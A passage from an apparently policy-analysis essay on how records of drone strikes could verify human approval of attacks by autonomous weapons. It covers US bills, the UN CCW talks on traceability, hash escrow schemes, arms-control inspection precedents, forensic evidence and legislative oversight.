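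The EU's six-month period would be far too short for records of strikes. The Hawija footage reportedly reappeared after ten years, and the inquiry into Minab has already lasted longer than six months. Other US law partly fills the gap, because federal agencies may not destroy their records without authority from the National Archives. But that rule does not ensure that a drone's recorder keeps raw video long enough for anyone to copy it. The Senate committee's draft includes a section headed "Records retention requirement", but it is among the provisions on Pentagon organisation, far from those on AI.

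The HALO Act's anti-tamper clause would not necessarily stop a weapon's owner from editing its logs. In Pentagon usage, anti-tamper measures mainly stop an enemy who captures a weapon from studying or copying its technology. The act's "secure logging" requirement comes closer to protecting the logs, but officials must verify it only in the review before fielding, and under section 4, semi-autonomous weapons that cannot operate autonomously are exempt from that review. A person selects each target for these weapons, so the check would be missing where a record of human approval is most meaningful. Adding one sentence to require that each record's hash be sent promptly to a body outside the Pentagon would close much of this gap.

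Neither bill would let an independent investigator examine a strike record. The HALO Act would require systems that cleared Pentagon staff can audit. Kelly's bill would give Congress a classified briefing at least twice a year on trends and risks found in a central repository of incidents. Members of Congress could learn, for example, that image recognition fails in fog without seeing the record of any strike.

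The repository would include cases where a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. Archives of successful hits, like Ukraine's, leave such cases out. Kelly wants to model the repository on aviation safety reporting, which works partly because pilots can report mistakes without much fear of punishment. Protecting people who report mistakes can conflict with criminal investigation, which is a reason to keep the strike records separate from the repository.

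A strike like Minab might not enter the repository. If the missile hit the building the commander meant to hit, and the software worked as designed, there was no malfunction and no departure from the commander's intent. The secretary would then decide whether to classify the strike as another "safety-related event".

### How logs could reopen a legal review

The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but Pentagon policy requires a legal review like the one in the protocol's Article 36 before a weapon is first used. At that point, lawyers have only trial data. Strike records could later show that the weapon no longer works as it did in the trials, or that crews use it in ways the lawyers never considered.

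Suppose that in trials over open farmland, 2% of the software's "armed person" labels were wrong, and the lawyers approved the weapon on that basis. Crews then use it in a town, and the log shows that operators rejected 40 of 500 labels (8%) as mistaken, compared with about ten expected at the trial rate. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the lawyers should ask whether the weapon is still lawful to use in towns, and under what conditions. The log could also show that operators take eight seconds per decision instead of the thirty assumed in the trials, or that the drones run a version of the software that nobody reviewed.

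Section 3 of the HALO Act requires continuous monitoring to find changes in a system or its surroundings that call for more testing or another legal review. Section 4 withdraws an earlier approval from a new variant if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "materially differ". The variant then needs a new legal analysis before development and another before fielding. Kelly's bill requires new tests after a significant software update or change of environment, but does not mention a new legal review. Article 12 of the EU act similarly requires logs that help identify substantial modifications, which trigger a new assessment of the system.

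Neither US bill specifies how large a change must be to require a new review, or expressly requires the monitors to examine the strike records. With frequent software updates, an official could treat each one as minor until the weapon had little in common with the one the lawyers approved. The original review could prevent this by setting limits. For example, it could approve the weapon only for a specific software version and type of terrain, and require a new review if operators reject more than 4% of labels.

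A limit on rejections would fail if operators approved everything, because the log would show no rejections and the weapon would seem to have improved. Reviewers would also have to compare a random sample of approved labels with video of the impact and reports from the ground.

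## International inspection: the UN talks and the arms-control precedents

None of the US texts would let another country see a strike record. Foreign inspectors could see one only if the state that carried out the strike agreed, either afterward or in advance through a treaty. The obvious place to negotiate such a treaty is Geneva, where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a text.

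### How traceability dropped out of the UN text

From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted "elements" that a future agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) might contain. The GGE's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 requires states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have violated the law of war. It does not specify who should receive the reports, and has no clause on storing approvals or outside verification. It does limit the number of engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously, the one limit that a complete log would make easy to check.

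The June 2026 draft went further and would have required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapons work, according to a South Korean magazine article, 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). On 2 September, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. Italy defended traceability as a safeguard against unintended engagements. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham defined it as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. That is close to an audit trail, but the definition doesn't mention the person who approved the attack.

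The group's final report of 4 September contains neither this definition nor any other reference to traceability. It also drops the limit on the number of engagements. Moon Ah-young of the Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who attended the talks, told 한겨레21 that this weakens the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

The report also defines LAWS as any combination of weapons and other components that is capable of identifying, selecting and attacking a target without intervention by a human operator. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," the chair explained, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore seem to count as a LAWS even if a person approved every strike. Strike records could show that people had controlled how the drone was used, but not that it fell outside the definition.

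The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category and it determines which objects to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. A record of the operator's instruction would help distinguish these cases, since "the six vehicles on the bridge" is a specific group and "armoured vehicles in this valley" is a category.

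Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it is not always possible to determine in advance which components make up a networked weapon, because one sensor may find the target in the first attack and a different one in the next. Inspectors who had fitted recorders to the drone and its console might therefore have no data from the sensor or program that found the target.

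### What the November decision left open

On 21 November 2026 the CCW's review conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether its rules would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook but failed to get consensus, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

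The number of states calling the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also judged the September report good enough to start from, though it thought the text did not reflect all the progress made.

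However, a state can want a binding treaty without wanting inspectors. A treaty could require human control and leave each government to check its own forces, much as states now investigate their own violations of the Geneva Conventions. The September report no longer mentions traceability, so supporters of strike records would have to restore the term, and a single objection would keep it out.

Before the experts adopted their report, Turkey, which exports armed drones, said it accepted the text on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations and did not require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. That list does not include strike records, and the Gubrud–Altmann scheme avoids inspecting source code. But Turkey also insisted that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument, and without such an instrument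 nobody would have a right to demand strike records.

Willing states could negotiate outside the CCW, as others did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined that ban. If they also stayed out of a treaty on strike records, it would not cover many of the strikes that cause disputes, though its members could at least test the verification equipment with one another.

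### The case against inspection

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, concluded in 2021 that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". It opposed a global ban, partly because it expected any commitments by Russia or China to be empty, but it recommended that the United States look for technical means of verification. Altmann largely agrees that compliance can't be verified by examining a weapon before use, but thinks it could be verified by checking records of the weapon's attacks afterwards.

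The sceptics' stronger argument is that cheating would put states that obey a ban at a disadvantage. A state that obeys must keep an operator and a working link for every attack. Altmann accepts that against a roughly equal enemy, a few seconds' delay can mean losing the target, or losing the drone before it fires. If the enemy secretly lets its drones choose their own targets, only the honest state runs these risks. Fear of such cheating can also lead states that meant to comply to keep forbidden weapons in reserve. Verification is supposed to remove that fear, but in a short war inspectors would open the records too late to do so.

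Most of this burden comes from the ban rather than from the records. An army whose operators already approve each strike and save the video loses almost no speed by sending out a hash. States could therefore agree to keep checkable records without agreeing to a ban. The drawback is that an autonomous attack would then break no rule as long as the log described it truthfully.

Inspectors would also learn things an enemy wants to know. Altmann proposes a delay for this reason, but it would give less protection in a long war like Ukraine's, now in its fifth year, because crews may still be using last winter's cameras and routes. An international inspectorate also employs people from many countries, and a government at war will suspect that some of them pass information to their own governments.

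Even a technically convincing scheme might not change many votes. Altmann notes that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for rejecting treaties they disliked for other reasons. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1999, after a debate in which verification was a major issue. The National Academies published reports on the technical questions in 2002 and 2012, but the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty. A treaty on strike records would also need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

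### Leaving the hashes with an intermediary

Altmann also suggests a weaker variant that could start before any treaty exists. States would send the hashes of their strike records to a trusted intermediary as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce suspicion between rivals. The intermediary would confirm, when asked, that a recording was authentic, but would not inspect anything.

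Suppose an army deposits 400 hashes with the intermediary in March, and villagers then accuse it of letting a drone choose its own target on the 12th. The army produces a video in which an operator selects the target. The intermediary hashes the file, finds the same hash in its archive and confirms that it arrived at 14:09 on the 12th, two minutes after the impact. This shows that the army did not fabricate the video in response to the accusation.

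This helps a state that wants to clear its name, but a state with something to hide can decline to produce the file. A dishonest state could also prepare two versions of a record, deposit the hashes of both and later produce whichever looked better. To make that harder, the intermediary could number the deposits and disclose how many it received each day. If an army admitted to six strikes on the 12th but had deposited twelve hashes that day, it would have to explain the other six.

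Governments that distrust each other would have to accept the same intermediary, and Altmann does not name a candidate. They could avoid agreeing on one by sending the same hashes to two institutions, each trusted by a different side. A second copy would add hardly any risk because hashes reveal so little.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains one of the most intrusive inspection rights in arms control. Any party can demand an inspection of any place on another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can block an abusive request only by a three-quarters vote of its members within 12 hours. The accused state can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment, removing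 papers and logging off computers.

By 2025, no state had ever demanded such an inspection. A search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and might seem to clear a guilty government, and the accused could retaliate with a demand of its own. In October 2021, 45 states used a milder procedure in the same article to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but did not ask for inspectors. The OPCW's routine inspections have a much better record. By 2023, its inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that member states had declared.

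For strike records, this favours random checks, as Gubrud suggested in 2014, over inspections held only after one government accuses another. Managed access would also work well. Inspectors could watch the video in a room at the defence ministry, with the on-screen coordinates covered, and leave without a copy. They would first need to hash the complete file on their own trusted computer, because otherwise the ministry could show them a different file.

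Strike records leave inspectors without the kind of physical evidence that chemical weapons do. Chemical agents can leave traces in soil or on walls for weeks, and inspectors can take their own samples, but a strike record exists only where its owner stored it. If the owner deletes the file, a hash held elsewhere proves that the file existed but cannot restore its contents.

### A commission that needs consent

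The law of war already has a standing body for examining incidents. Article 90 of Additional Protocol I created the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which has 15 independent members and began work in 1991. It can investigate alleged grave breaches and other serious violations without further permission if both the accuser and the accused have accepted its authority in advance. In all other cases it needs the consent of the parties. More than 70 states have accepted its authority in advance, but the United States has not.

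The commission didn't begin its first investigation until 2017, after an explosion in eastern Ukraine hit a vehicle of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and killed a paramedic. The OSCE asked the commission to lead a forensic inquiry, which concluded that an anti-vehicle mine had caused the explosion and that the OSCE had not been the intended target.

The US attack on the hospital in Kunduz in 2015 would have been a natural case for the commission. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, called for an investigation, and the commission offered its services to the United States and Afghanistan. Neither government gave the necessary consent, so the commission could not compare the gunship's recordings with accounts from people on the ground. That kind of comparison exposed the errors at Uruzgan.

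The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, an existing body set up under Article 90 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, could examine strike records. Its members could interview the operator and the commander as well as watch the video. It may publish its findings only if all the parties to the conflict ask it to, which should make a nervous defence ministry more willing to cooperate. But it is a poor model because it needs consent, which a government will usually refuse once it knows that its own records are damaging.

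Consent in advance is better, but a state can withdraw it, as Russia did in 2019 after having accepted the commission's authority. A state that leaves the arrangement cannot, however, take back the hashes it has already deposited. It could still refuse to hand over the files, but any it released later, perhaps under a different government, could be checked against those hashes.

### Sealed declarations of nuclear sites

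Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed in 2019 that a state could declare all its nuclear sites at once without immediately revealing where they were. They had North Korea in mind. A full list of its sites would be useful for disarmament, but an enemy could also use it to choose what to bomb. Under their "cryptographic escrow", the state would commit to the complete list through hashes, then reveal it one part at a time as negotiations progressed. Inspectors would visit each site after the state revealed it, and the state could not change the rest of the list between disclosures.

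The method can also reveal missing entries. If foreign intelligence finds a suspicious site, inspectors can ask the state to open the entry for that location. If the state cannot, its original declaration was incomplete.

The same test would work for strikes. At the end of each day, an army would commit to a list of every place it had attacked. If villagers later documented an attack, the army would have to open the matching entry or admit that there was none. Suppose an army leaves 10% of its strikes off the list and outsiders independently document 20 strikes. The chance that all 20 are on the list is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the outsiders have about an 88% chance of catching at least one omission. This assumes that outsiders are as likely to document an omitted strike as any other. An army would probably omit attacks in places where it expected no witnesses, which would lower the chance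 of catching one.

Strikes are harder to inspect than nuclear sites for two reasons. A nuclear site usually stays where it is, so inspectors can compare it with the declaration years later, whereas rain, repairs and further shelling soon change the scene of a strike. Outsiders must also prove which army carried out the strike before they can demand its log entry, and that may be the hardest part when both sides fly the same Chinese drones.

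No treaty has adopted the escrow, so it has no record of use. States can test such methods long before they trust each other enough to rely on them, and Altmann points to joint nuclear projects as models. In one, Britain and Norway practised verifying the dismantling of a warhead and swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain sending the inspectors. Two armed forces could do the same with staged drone attacks, including some in which the host tried to pass off an autonomous attack as a human decision.

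### Evidence that needs no cooperation

Kallenborn proposes judging how a weapon was used from evidence that its owner cannot withhold: the wreckage, the speed of the weapon's reactions and the scale of the attack. Investigators could combine this evidence with intercepted orders, and other governments could respond to violations with sanctions. This approach would work even against a state that had not signed any agreement.

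Wreckage gives the best evidence about what a drone could do. Kallenborn considers the lack of a chip designed for AI strong evidence that a drone had no autonomous capability, but finding one proves little, since the chip may only steady the drone's final approach to a target an operator has chosen. The drones investigators recover are also an unrepresentative sample, because those that exploded on their targets are in fragments and most of the intact ones crashed or were brought down by jamming before they attacked anything. If the enemy's army collected the wreck, a neutral laboratory would also have to rule out tampering.

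A case from Libya shows that a drone's capability does not prove how it was used. A UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could have the technology. Settling the matter would have required either the drone's log of that attack or a record from its control station.

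Reaction speed gives more direct evidence about an individual strike. If a drone turns towards a man a tenth of a second after he steps out of a doorway, no remote operator can have ordered the turn, because human reaction and radio delay take longer. But the operator may have marked the man as a target before he went indoors, leaving the software only to find him again. A slow reaction does not prove human control either, since a programmer can add a delay.

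The scale of an attack can prove that some strikes lacked individual approval, but not which ones. Suppose 200 drones attack 200 moving vehicles within 20 seconds, and intelligence has established that only 40 operators were on duty. If each operator needs 10 seconds to choose a target, they could have chosen at most 80 during the attack, so at least 120 vehicles had no individual approval in those 20 seconds. This reasoning fails if the operators had marked the vehicles earlier.

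Forensics can therefore show that a state probably used autonomous weapons, which may be enough for sanctions. A log recovered from a drone might even show that it received a release command at 14:06:52. But the log would not normally identify who sent the command or preserve what was on that person's screen, so investigators would still depend on the owner's records to verify that a person approved a particular strike.

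### Telling the legislature instead

Governments that refuse foreign inspectors might accept oversight by their own lawmakers. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a government notify a cleared committee of its legislature within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous weapon. The proposal was written for offensive cyber weapons but could apply to drones with few changes. The notice would describe the intended targets and the foreseeable harm, and confirm that someone had assessed whether the attack was proportionate. The committee could then hold a closed session to question the officials who made the assessment, and publish a redacted finding.

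The questioning matters because a ministry can easily write a notice assuring lawmakers that everything is in order. Several officials would find it harder to keep a false story consistent when asked repeatedly what they examined and when. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no direct test of this idea in secret oversight, and that legislators tend to neglect such laborious work.

They also compared six existing oversight bodies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today:

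| Body | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| US congressional intelligence committees | Can receive notice of covert action, but not of operations run under military authority |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Generally may not examine ongoing operations |
| Australian intelligence committee | May not review particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| French parliamentary delegation | Barred from ongoing operations and the government's instructions for them |
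| German control panel | Oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| Indian defence committee | No legal right to classified operational briefings |

In several of these countries, the law that gives lawmakers access to secrets also keeps them from reviewing individual operations. Malik and colleagues prefer to start from Canada's rule, under which a minister can block the review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. They would add the duty to notify at the start of an operation, so that a record exists outside the executive.

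The United States already has something similar for drone strikes. The defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, which mainly means an attempt to kill or capture a specific person. The dispute over the boat strikes is a reason to be cautious about relying on such duties, because the Pentagon reportedly failed to send Congress the required execute orders.

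The proposed notice would also cover the authorisation to deploy a weapon, which may come before dozens of strikes. If a government authorised a swarm for a week, the committee would receive one notice and no record of who, if anyone, approved each attack. The law could require the government to attach the authorisation file's hash to the notice and to deposit hashes of the strike records as they accumulated. Lawmakers could later demand any record and use its hash to check whether anyone had changed it.

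Unlike international inspection, legislative oversight is something a country can adopt alone, without showing an enemy anything or waiting for consensus in Geneva. It would do little to convince that enemy, or the relatives of people killed abroad, who have no vote in the country doing the checking. It also depends on a legislature that can stand up to its government. Malik and colleagues find no Chinese institution with a comparable mandate, so the method would not answer the US commission's doubts about whether US rivals were complying.
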